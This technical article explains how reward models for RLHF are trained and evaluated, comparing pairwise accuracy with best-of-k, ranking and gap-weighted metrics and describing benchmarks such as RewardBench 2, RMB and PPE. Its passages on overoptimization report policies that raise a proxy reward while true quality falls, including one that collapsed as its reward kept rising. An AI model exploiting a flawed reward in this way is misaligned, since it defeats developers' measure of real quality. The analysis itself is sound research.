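# Pairwise accuracy and its alternatives for evaluating reward models: best-of-k, listwise and gap-weighted metrics

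## Reward models and the pairwise accuracy score

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses, and a higher score should mean a better response. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People cannot grade every response during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and use its scores for the rest of the training. The *policy* is the language model that produces the responses. The *gold reward* is the measure of quality that the scores should track. It may be human judgement, a check of the answer to a maths problem or, in many experiments, the score of a stronger reward model.

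Developers usually judge a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often it gives the higher score to the better of two responses. This number is easy to compute and interpret. But a reward model is meant to select good responses or help train a good policy, and several research groups have found that pairwise accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it does so. Other tests measure whether a reward model picks the one correct response among several, how well it ranks a whole list, or whether it correctly orders the pairs that differ most in quality.

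### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a typical way to build one. The team took a language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to produce a score.

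Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. The higher-ranked response in each pair is called *chosen* and the lower-ranked one *rejected*.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that a person favours the first as

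$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The difference between the two scores, the *reward margin*, is thus the log odds of the preference. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 a 73% chance, a margin of 3 a 95% chance. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the labels, with $y^+$ for the chosen and $y^-$ for the rejected response:

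$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

If the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it scores 3 points lower, the pair adds about 3.05, and the next update moves the two scores towards the right order.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own, and scores for responses to different prompts can't be meaningfully compared.

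### Pairwise accuracy and why it became the default

Given $n$ test pairs that played no part in training, pairwise accuracy is the share in which the chosen response scores higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\,\big].$$

The standard test of this kind is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), built at the Allen Institute for AI. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, so a random scorer gets 50%. The main set has 2,985 prompts on ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. A typical reasoning item pairs working code with a buggy version of the same code. The team looked for pairs with a verifiable reason why one response is better, so that a good reward model could in principle get every pair right.

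Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling of older test sets, which consist of people's raw preferences, at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labelers agreed among themselves about 73% of the time. The InstructGPT paper reports that its reward models matched the labelers they were trained on in 72.4% of comparisons and a held-out group in 69.6%, so they agreed with labelers about as often as another human would. An accuracy figure means little without the test set's ceiling. On the first RewardBench leaderboard, an overall score of 72.4 was enough only for the bottom of the top twenty open models, and the leader scored 89.0.

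Pairwise accuracy measures almost exactly what the training loss optimizes, which is putting pairs in the right order, so developers can hold back some of their preference data as a test set without collecting more. The labels are also fairly cheap, since a labeler only has to say which response is better, not how good it is. The team behind an early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), first asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Ratings can carry more information per label, but the team found it hard to tell from them how well a labeler was doing. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) say a main reason for the metric's popularity is that it requires only preference labels, not access to the gold reward itself.

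Scoring a few thousand fixed pairs also takes far less compute than training a policy with each candidate reward model and evaluating the result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this training the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the reinforcement learning run for one 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model took about 320 GPU-days.

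Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart two responses are, both in score and in quality. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by a small margin counts as much as one it orders correctly by a large margin, and misordering two nearly equal answers counts as much as scoring a dangerous answer above a safe one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state formally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, not on the separation between their scores. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the scores.

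### What developers do with the scores

The simpler use is *best-of-N reranking*. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and the order of the other responses does not affect the result.

A reward model's pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it selects the best response, as a constructed example with sixteen responses, and therefore 120 pairs, shows. Suppose one reward model always scores the best response highest and scores the other fifteen at random. It gets the 15 pairs containing the best response right and, on average, half of the remaining 105, so its accuracy is about 56%, even though it always selects the best response. A second reward model ranks the best fifteen responses correctly but scores the worst response above them all. Its accuracy is 88%,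 but it always selects the worst response. Real reward models are less extreme than these two.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In each round the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

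where the KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the score that a response will get. The update depends on the *advantage*, roughly the amount by which the actual score beats the prediction: its sign decides whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size decides how strongly. PPO also clips each update so that one step cannot carry the policy far.

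The value function is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 of them in that paper), and the group supplies its own baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here every score affects every update. If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, their mean is 0 and their advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, so the update makes the third response neither more nor less likely. If the last score drops to −9, the order, the pairwise accuracy and the winner of best-of-4 reranking stay the same. But the mean falls to −1.5 and the advantages become 0.80, 0.57, 0.34 and −1.71, so the update now makes the mediocre third response more likely.

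Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the advantages in groups whose scores are close together. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.03 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −3, so when a reward model barely distinguishes the responses, noise in its scores counts as much as a clear difference would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this inflation among the method's biases.

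Some developers use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to avoid the reinforcement learning loop. The reward model scores two responses, and the higher-scored one is labeled chosen and the other rejected. A classification loss then raises the policy's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting policy. Training uses only the order of the two scores, so this use of a reward model is the closest to what pairwise accuracy measures.

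All of these methods risk *overoptimization*, in which optimizing too hard against a reward model lowers the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized against the smaller models. As optimization increased, the gold model's reward first rose and then fell, under both best-of-N and PPO. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already found the same effect with human judges, whose preferences were negatively correlated with the reward model's scores under the strongest optimization.

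### What it means for a test score to predict

To evaluate a test, researchers score a set of reward models on it, measure how well each model performs in use, and correlate the two sets of results. The two most common correlation coefficients, Pearson and Spearman, both range from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two sets order the reward models.

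A few very bad reward models can inflate the Pearson correlation between pairwise accuracy and policy performance. Suppose five decent reward models have pairwise accuracies of 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88%, and the policies trained with them score 63, 62, 61, 60 and 64 on some exam. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both zero, so the accuracy test is useless for choosing among these five. Now add two broken reward models with accuracies of 50 and 52%, whose policies score 30 and 31. Pearson jumps to 0.98, while Spearman, which uses only ranks, rises to 0.64. The seven points show that the test can identify a broken reward model, but they don't help a developer choose between models at 84% and 88%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a benchmark separated PPO results only at the low-scoring end.

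*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well pairwise accuracy predicts *regret*, the gold reward that a developer loses by optimizing against an imperfect copy instead of the original. The study trained ten reward models from the same base, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as its imperfect copies. Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a Pearson correlation with regret of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO (Spearman 0.75 and 0.61). These correlations are substantial, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. Flipping labels is also a rather artificial way to make reward models differ, and the correlation may well be weaker among reward models with different bases and training data.

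There are signs that pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. Frick and colleagues report that among the top reward models of 2024, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative judges, which are language models instructed to rate or compare responses and can replace a scalar reward model. The judges had similar scores on pairwise benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

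Findings like these have led researchers to look for other formats, such as best-of-k accuracy, the share of prompts on which the one correct response among k gets the top score. But a new benchmark rarely changes only the format. When Malik and colleagues went from one rejected response per prompt to three, they also introduced new prompts and responses, and any of these changes could affect how well the scores predict the results of reranking and reinforcement learning. This leaves open whether another format predicts those results better than pairwise accuracy does and, if so, whether the format itself is the cause.

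## From winning pairs to picking the best of k

A best-of-k test item has a prompt, one correct response and k−1 wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the correct response the highest score. Best-of-k accuracy is mathematically close to pairwise accuracy, and for many reward models one score nearly determines the other, although best-of-k looks like a more realistic test because it resembles best-of-N reranking. The two metrics diverge when a reward model's errors cluster on certain prompts or occur among its highest scores.

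### Passing an item means winning every pair

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the correct response comes out on top exactly when it outscores each of the k−1 wrong ones. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, write best-of-k accuracy as a product over those comparisons:

$$\text{best-of-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_{i,j}^-)\,\big].$$

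The product of the comparison results is 1 if the correct response wins all its comparisons and 0 otherwise. Pairwise accuracy averages the same results. If a reward model ranks the correct response above two of the three incorrect ones in a best-of-4 item, it therefore scores two-thirds on that item for pairwise accuracy and 0 for best-of-4 accuracy.

Pairwise accuracy on these pairs limits best-of-k accuracy. If the reward model wins a share $a$ of the pairs, its best-of-k accuracy is between $1-(k-1)(1-a)$ and $a$. With 90% of pairs won and k = 4, the range is 70 to 90%. Accuracy is 70% if no prompt has more than one lost pair, because the lost 10% of pairs are then spread over 30% of the prompts. It is 90% if the model loses all three pairs on a tenth of the prompts and wins every pair on the rest. With k = 16, the range widens to 0 to 90%.

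None of this holds for a generative judge that reads all the candidates together and names the best one, because the response it picks from four may not be the one it prefers when it compares the same responses two at a time.

### Errors that cluster on a few prompts cost less

Let $q$ be the chance, on a given prompt, that the correct response outscores a random wrong one. If the wrong candidates are independent draws, the correct response beats all of them with probability $q^{k-1}$. Averaging over prompts gives

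$$\text{best-of-}k\text{ accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\,k-1}\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^{k-1},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[q]$ is the pairwise accuracy. The inequality is Jensen's, and for k above 2 the two sides are equal only if $q$ is the same on every prompt. The more $q$ varies, the higher the best-of-k accuracy for a given pairwise accuracy.

Suppose reward model A has $q = 0.9$ on every prompt, while reward model B has $q = 1$ on 90% of prompts and $q = 0$ on the rest. Both have 90% pairwise accuracy. At k = 4, A's best-of-k accuracy is $0.9^3$ = 72.9% and B's is 90%. At k = 16, A's drops to 21% and B's is still 90%. B is clearly the better choice for reranking pools that each contain one correct response. But if the scores are used to label pairs for DPO, A and B mislabel the same number of pairs, so best-of-k accuracy exaggerates the difference between them.

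Variation in $q$ also explains why a random scorer gets 25% on a best-of-4 test rather than $0.5^3$ = 12.5%. All three comparisons use the same score for the correct response, so if that score is high, the response probably wins all three. For a random scorer, $q$ is effectively uniform between 0 and 1, so the mean of $q^{k-1}$ is exactly $1/k$. Noise in the correct response's score also makes $q$ vary for a real reward model, even if all prompts are equally hard.

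RMGAP contains 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, and each prompt asks for a style that only one of the four fits. The strongest scalar reward model in Zhou and Li's study had a pairwise accuracy of 69.97% and a best-of-4 accuracy of 49.16%. They take such gaps as a sign that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily lead to effective selection. But cubing the pairwise accuracy, which assumes a constant $q$, predicts a best-of-4 accuracy of only 34.3%, so the model did much better than that calculation would suggest.

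A fairer prediction accounts for the correct response's score being shared by every comparison with a wrong response. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two normal distributions of equal width, the same distance apart on every prompt. A pairwise accuracy of 69.97% then implies a best-of-4 accuracy of about 47%, close to the 49.16% that Zhou and Li measured. For a weaker model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, a pairwise accuracy of 62.68% implies 38%, and the measured figure was 39.26%. So for these two models, the drop from pairwise to best-of-4 accuracy comes almost entirely from the harder format, and the best-of-4 score adds little to pairwise accuracy.

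Pairwise accuracy does not always predict how well a reward model picks the best response. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy for reward models that judge responses about videos. R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward had similar pairwise accuracies (68.4 and 67.0%), but their best-of-N accuracies were 44.8 and 36.6%. Skywork-VL-Reward was slightly ahead of IXC-2.5-Reward in pairwise accuracy (74.4 against 74.0%) but behind it in best-of-N accuracy (46.7 against 48.7%).

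When responses are simply right or wrong, some researchers report a related metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the chance that a random correct response outscores a random wrong one. If the two responses may come from different prompts, a reward model can get a high AUROC just by giving higher scores on easy prompts, which doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that AUROC on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, fell from 0.79 when responses were pooled across tasks to 0.75 for comparisons within a task.

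### When the score is quality plus noise

The simplest model of an imperfect reward model takes the gold reward $g$ and adds independent noise $z$:

$$r = g + z, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_g^2), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_z^2).$$

The correlation between score and gold reward is then $\rho = \sigma_g/\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_z^2}$, and it determines everything else. For two random responses, the gold gap and the reward margin are also normal variables with correlation $\rho$. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which gives

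$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Wen and colleagues use this model too. They leave the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but for normal variables it reduces to this formula.

For best-of-N reranking, let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.51 for N = 100). A perfect picker gets an expected gold reward of $\sigma_g m_N$. The reward model's pick has an expected score of $(\sigma_g/\rho)\,m_N$, because noise makes the scores more spread out than the gold rewards. Responses with a score of $r$ have an average gold reward of $\rho^2 r$, so the pick's expected gold reward is $\rho\,\sigma_g m_N$. The reward model therefore achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the perfect picker's gain for any N.

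With equal variances of quality and noise, $\rho$ is 0.71 and pairwise accuracy is 75%. At N = 16, the pick is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random response, compared with 1.77 for a perfect picker. The pick's score suggests an improvement of 2.5, of which only half is real. Other accuracies give the following shares:

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of a perfect picker's gain ($\rho$) | Share of the apparent gain that is real ($\rho^2$) |
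|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Under this model, the choice of test format hardly matters. Pairwise accuracy, the chance of picking the best of k, rank correlation and gap-weighted accuracy (which counts each pair in proportion to its gold gap) all rise with $\rho$, so with enough test data they would all rank a set of reward models in the same order. Since pairwise labels are the cheapest, a developer would have no reason to collect any other kind.

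Under the model, a larger N also never hurts, because $m_N$ keeps growing and the real share of the gain stays constant. Actual reward models don't always behave this way. Wen and colleagues plotted the real share against pairwise accuracy for their reward models under best-of-N and found outliers far from the predicted curve. They also tracked the gold reward as N rose to 1,280. It hardly fell when it came from a model trained on clean labels. But when it came from a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, it eventually declined for nearly all the other reward models, which independent normal noise can't explain.

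### Rare bad responses with the highest scores

The quality of the selected response can decline as the pool grows if a few bad responses get very high scores. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses are bad but score above everything else, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N reranking then picks a bad response whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. That is 3.9% for pools of 4, 14.9% for pools of 16 and 63% for pools of 100.

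This flaw barely lowers pairwise accuracy. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one bad response, so a reward model that orders all other pairs correctly has an accuracy of about 98%. Compare it with a reward model that has only normal noise and a pairwise accuracy of 90%, and suppose that a bad response is worth as much as an average one. At N = 4, the flawed model gets about 96% of a perfect picker's gain and the noisy model 95%. The flawed model falls to 85% at N = 16 and 37% at N = 100, where the noisy model still gets 95%. The flawed model would score higher on both a pairwise test and a best-of-4 test, but it would be a poor choice for a developer who samples a hundred responses.

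Switching from pairs to groups of four therefore does little to reveal this kind of error. A best-of-4 test includes some of the bad responses, but they lower the reward model's score by only about 4 points, and the total doesn't distinguish these errors from ordinary mistakes. To see the damage at N = 100, a developer needs to test on pools of roughly that size or closely examine the responses the reward model scores highest.

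Iyengar gives an exact formula for the general case in which each response is either correct or wrong. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let $R_b$ be the chance that a random response falls in bin $b$ or lower (with $R_0 = 0$), and let $c_b$ be the share of responses in bin $b$ that are correct. The top-scoring response of N is then correct with probability

$$P_N = \sum_b \big(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\big)\,c_b.$$

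The difference in brackets is the chance that the highest score in the pool falls in bin $b$. As N grows, the highest score becomes more likely to fall in the top bin, so success converges to the share of correct responses in that bin. This limit doesn't depend on how well the reward model orders the responses in lower bins.

Even with only three bins, the formula produces overoptimization. Suppose 50% of responses are in the bottom bin, where 20% are correct, 49% are in the middle bin, where 80% are correct, and 1% are in the top bin, where none are correct. A single random response is correct 49% of the time. Best-of-4 raises that to 73%, but best-of-16 gives 68% and best-of-100 only 29%. When N is small, the reward model is mostly choosing between the bottom and middle bins, and it correctly prefers the middle one. As N grows, the sample is more likely to include a response from the top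 bin, which the reward model picks even though it is wrong.

Iyengar also separates two conditions for success in reranking: the pool must contain a correct response, and the selector must pick it. A best-of-k item always contains a correct response, so it tests only selection. Real pools often contain none. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. Given its actual solve rates, ten attempts would include a correct response for only 61% of the problems, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A reward model can't help when all ten attempts are wrong. On an easy problem, most of the pool may be correct, and the reward model only has to rank any one of the correct responses first. Best-of-k accuracy with exactly one correct response can therefore be well below or well above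 a developer's success rate in reranking.

### Chance level, ties and sampling error

A random scorer gets $1/k$ on a best-of-k test, so 40% at k = 4 is clearly better than chance, while 40% on pairs is worse. Malik and colleagues chose four candidates for RewardBench 2 partly for this reason. The distance from chance to a perfect score is 75 points instead of 50, which leaves more room to separate reward models in hard domains. A common correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

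$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

The correction is useful for averaging items with different numbers of candidates. For a fixed k, it doesn't change the ranking of the reward models. It also doesn't make scores from different formats equivalent. Reward model A from the earlier example, with $q = 0.9$ on every prompt, has a corrected score of 80% on pairs and 64% at k = 4, although its ability is the same in both tests. The formula is exact for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random, but few reward models work like that.

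Ties are rare for a scalar reward model with continuous scores but common for a generative judge that rates each response on a short scale. RMGAP's formula requires the correct response to score strictly higher than the others, so a tie counts as a loss. At k = 4, a judge that gave every response the same rating would get 0% rather than the 25% expected by chance. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored below chance when it rated responses one at a time, with 43.77% on pairs and 20.02% at k = 4. Conversely, if a program picks the first of several tied responses and the data always lists the correct one first, the correct response wins every tie it is in. A neutral rule gives the correct response $1/m$ credit when it shares the top score with $m-1$ others, which is what random tie-breaking gives on average. Under this rule, a judge with constant ratings gets $1/k$.

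Best-of-k test sets are often small enough for sampling error to matter. With $n$ prompts and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts that test whether a reward model recognises responses that follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Many of the best models score around 40% on these prompts, so the standard error is 3.9 points and the 95% interval is nearly 8 points either way. In Malik and colleagues' results, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2% and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 41.9%. Since both answered the same prompts, the standard error of the difference depends on how often one passed and the other failed. If that happened on 30% of the prompts, it would be 4.3 points, almost as large as the 4.7-point difference between the models. The overall RewardBench 2 score is less sensitive to this error because these prompts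 make up only one of six equally weighted domains.

Pairwise accuracy can be the more precise measure on the same data. The 160 prompts contain 480 pairs. If $q$ is about 0.74 on every prompt, which corresponds to 40% best-of-4 accuracy, and the comparisons are independent, pairwise accuracy has a standard error of 2.0 points. This is equivalent to 3.3 points of best-of-4 accuracy, compared with 3.9 when best-of-4 accuracy is measured directly. The advantage shrinks when results on the same prompt are positively correlated, as they usually are. The standard error must then account for the correlation among each prompt's three pairs, because treating all 480 as independent would understate it. So when errors are spread evenly across prompts, best-of-k accuracy is a somewhat noisier measure of the same ability. It adds information only if reward models differ in how their errors are distributed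 across prompts.

### What a small pairwise error guarantees

Normal noise is a favourable assumption. Other theoretical work examines what can go wrong when only the error rate is known. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model which orders all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but their proof doesn't show how much harm a few errors can do. The theory is still new, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) lists only two earlier studies that allow for an imperfect reward model in sampling methods like best-of-N.

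Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a single prompt and assume only that the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is small. This is the average disagreement between the reward model and the gold reward over two random responses from the policy. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as one half. They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the selected response beats a fresh response from the same policy. Regret here means the shortfall in win rate compared with some better policy $\pi^*$. Up to a constant factor, they prove that

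$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; N\,\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon) \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term is the loss caused by the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as under the policy, so it can amplify errors by at most a factor of N. The rare bad responses come close to this limit. They make up 1% of all responses, but 3.9% of the picks at N = 4 and 14.9% at N = 16. The second term measures how much of $\pi^*$'s probability exceeds M times the policy's probability for the same responses. It shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain responses that the policy rarely writes. The best N balances the two terms.

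Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound. For any method that only draws samples from the policy and sees their scores, there is a case in which the regret is nearly as large as that of best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal and proposed a more complicated selection rule, but they worked in a different setting, assuming a small squared error in the scores and measuring expected gold reward instead of win rate. The two objectives agree up to a constant factor when every response is either right or wrong, as on a maths problem, and in that case Huang and colleagues also found a well-tuned best-of-N optimal.

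The developer can avoid the danger of a large N by picking at random from the top $1/M$ of the pool, with M fixed in advance, instead of taking the top response. The bound then contains $M\varepsilon$ plus a $1/N$ term instead of $N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so additional samples no longer make it worse. In the example where 1% of responses are bad, a random choice from the top 25 of 100 would return a bad response 4% of the time, compared with 63% for the top response. However, when the reward model is reliable among the highest-scoring responses, the developer loses part of the benefit of a large pool.

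No such guarantee exists for expected gold reward. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the pairwise error approaches zero while the loss in gold reward is arbitrarily large. In these cases, the reward model gives the same top score to a block of responses, a small fraction of them worthless and the rest extremely valuable. Few pairs involve the worthless responses, so the pairwise error is tiny, but the loss from selecting one grows with the value of the others. They also show that when many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can misorder a substantial share of pairs, even though choosing the wrong response loses almost no gold reward. Both results occur because pairwise error ignores the size of the gap in gold reward.

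Even for win rate, the guarantee is too weak to be reassuring for a typical reward model. At 90% pairwise accuracy and N = 4, the first term of the bound is 0.92 if the hidden constant is 1, close to the maximum possible regret of 1. At N = 100, the bound is useful only if accuracy is at least about 99.9%. If the noise is normally distributed, however, 90% accuracy is enough to get 95% of a perfect picker's gain at any N. Best-of-N also depends on accuracy on the policy's own responses, while benchmarks usually measure accuracy on other models' responses. A developer who knows only that a reward model scores 90% on a benchmark therefore can't tell whether best-of-100 will work almost perfectly or mostly select bad responses.

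## How best-of-k test sets are built and scored

The meaning of a best-of-k score depends on which responses are in the test as well as how many. Building and scoring a test involves choosing prompts, collecting candidate responses, deciding which are correct and turning the reward model's scores into a result. RewardMATH, RMB, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and RewardBench 2 handle these steps quite differently, and changing the source of the candidates can affect the scores more than changing k.

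### Four ways to assemble the candidates

RewardMATH was designed to improve on RewardBench's maths pairs, each of which sets a human-written correct solution against a wrong one from GPT-4. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that the two solutions look too different, and that a single wrong solution is not enough to judge a reward model. RewardMATH draws its problems from the same source, a high-school-level set called MATH500, but gives each problem ten candidates, made up of one correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 and nine wrong solutions from a range of models. The reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so a random scorer gets 10%. The team also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 0.5 points when the correct solution comes second and 0.1 when it comes last.

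Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's ratings in *RMB*. They took 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 prompts that try to elicit harmful content, mainly from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and gathered responses from 14 models of very different strength. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features a good response should have and then rated every response on a five-point scale. A response that outscored at least two others could become the winner of a test item, with lower-rated responses as its losers. One prompt can yield several items, and k varies. The reward model has to rank the winner above every loser.

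Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's preference on 75.4% of a sample of RMB's helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of a sample of its harmlessness pairs, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for best-of-k items than for single pairs, because each item depends on several labels. If a quarter of the pair labels were wrong, independently of each other, only 42% of items with three losers would have all their labels right. The real share is probably higher, since one overrated winner can make several labels in the same item wrong.

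For PPE's correctness set, Frick and colleagues used five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini, answered up to 500 prompts from each benchmark 32 times. With some exceptions, the team dropped prompts that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. After further sampling, 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses remained. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, as they would in reranking or reinforcement learning, and any number of them may be correct.

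RewardBench 2, which the ICLR conference lists under the name *RewardEval*, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished messages from WildChat users, and Malik and colleagues checked that no prompt overlaps with twenty common evaluations. Outside one domain, Ties, where a question has several right answers, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. The method of labelling depends on the domain:

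- Factuality (475 prompts): GPT-4o judges which responses are accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picks the most accurate of each four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed.
- Precise instruction following (160): a program checks whether the response obeys the instruction.
- Maths (183): the most common answer among many samples serves as the reference, and a person checks every item.
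- Safety (450): GPT-4o grades responses against written rules on when to refuse, and a person checks every item.
- Focus (495): a model answers a slightly altered prompt, so its response is fluent but off-topic. The team checked this method by hand, but not every item.

Because the six domains count equally, one instruction-following item moves the overall score about three times as much as one Focus item.

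| Test set | Source of prompts | Candidates per item | Source of labels | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | MATH500 | 1 correct, 9 wrong | Known answers | The correct one scores highest |
| RMB, best-of-N set | Mainly WildChat | 1 winner, at least 2 losers | GPT-4 ratings | The winner beats every loser |
| PPE, correctness set | Five checkable benchmarks | 32, several may be correct | Programs | Any correct one scores highest among K |
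| RewardBench 2 | Mostly WildChat | 1 correct, 3 wrong (except Ties) | Programs, models and people | The correct one scores highest (except Ties) |

### Several correct answers and a curve

PPE's best-of-K curve gives the chance that the reward model's pick from K random responses is correct, for every K from 1 to 32. It has an exact form. Sort a prompt's 32 responses from highest to lowest score, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the $j$-th is correct and 0 if not. The $j$-th response wins if it is in the sample and none of those above it are, so

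$$P_K = \sum_{j=1}^{32} g_j\,\frac{\binom{32-j}{K-1}}{\binom{32}{K}}.$$

The curve is the average of $P_K$ over all prompts. At K = 1 it equals the share of correct responses, and at K = 32 it depends only on each prompt's top-scoring response.

Frick and colleagues reduce the curve to a few numbers. The *maximum achieved performance* is its highest point, wherever that falls, so it ignores any later decline from overoptimization. The *end score* is the value at K = 32. The *error with respect to ground truth* compares the pick with the best response in the sample $S_K$:

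$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(\text{pick}) - \max_{s\in S_K} g(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

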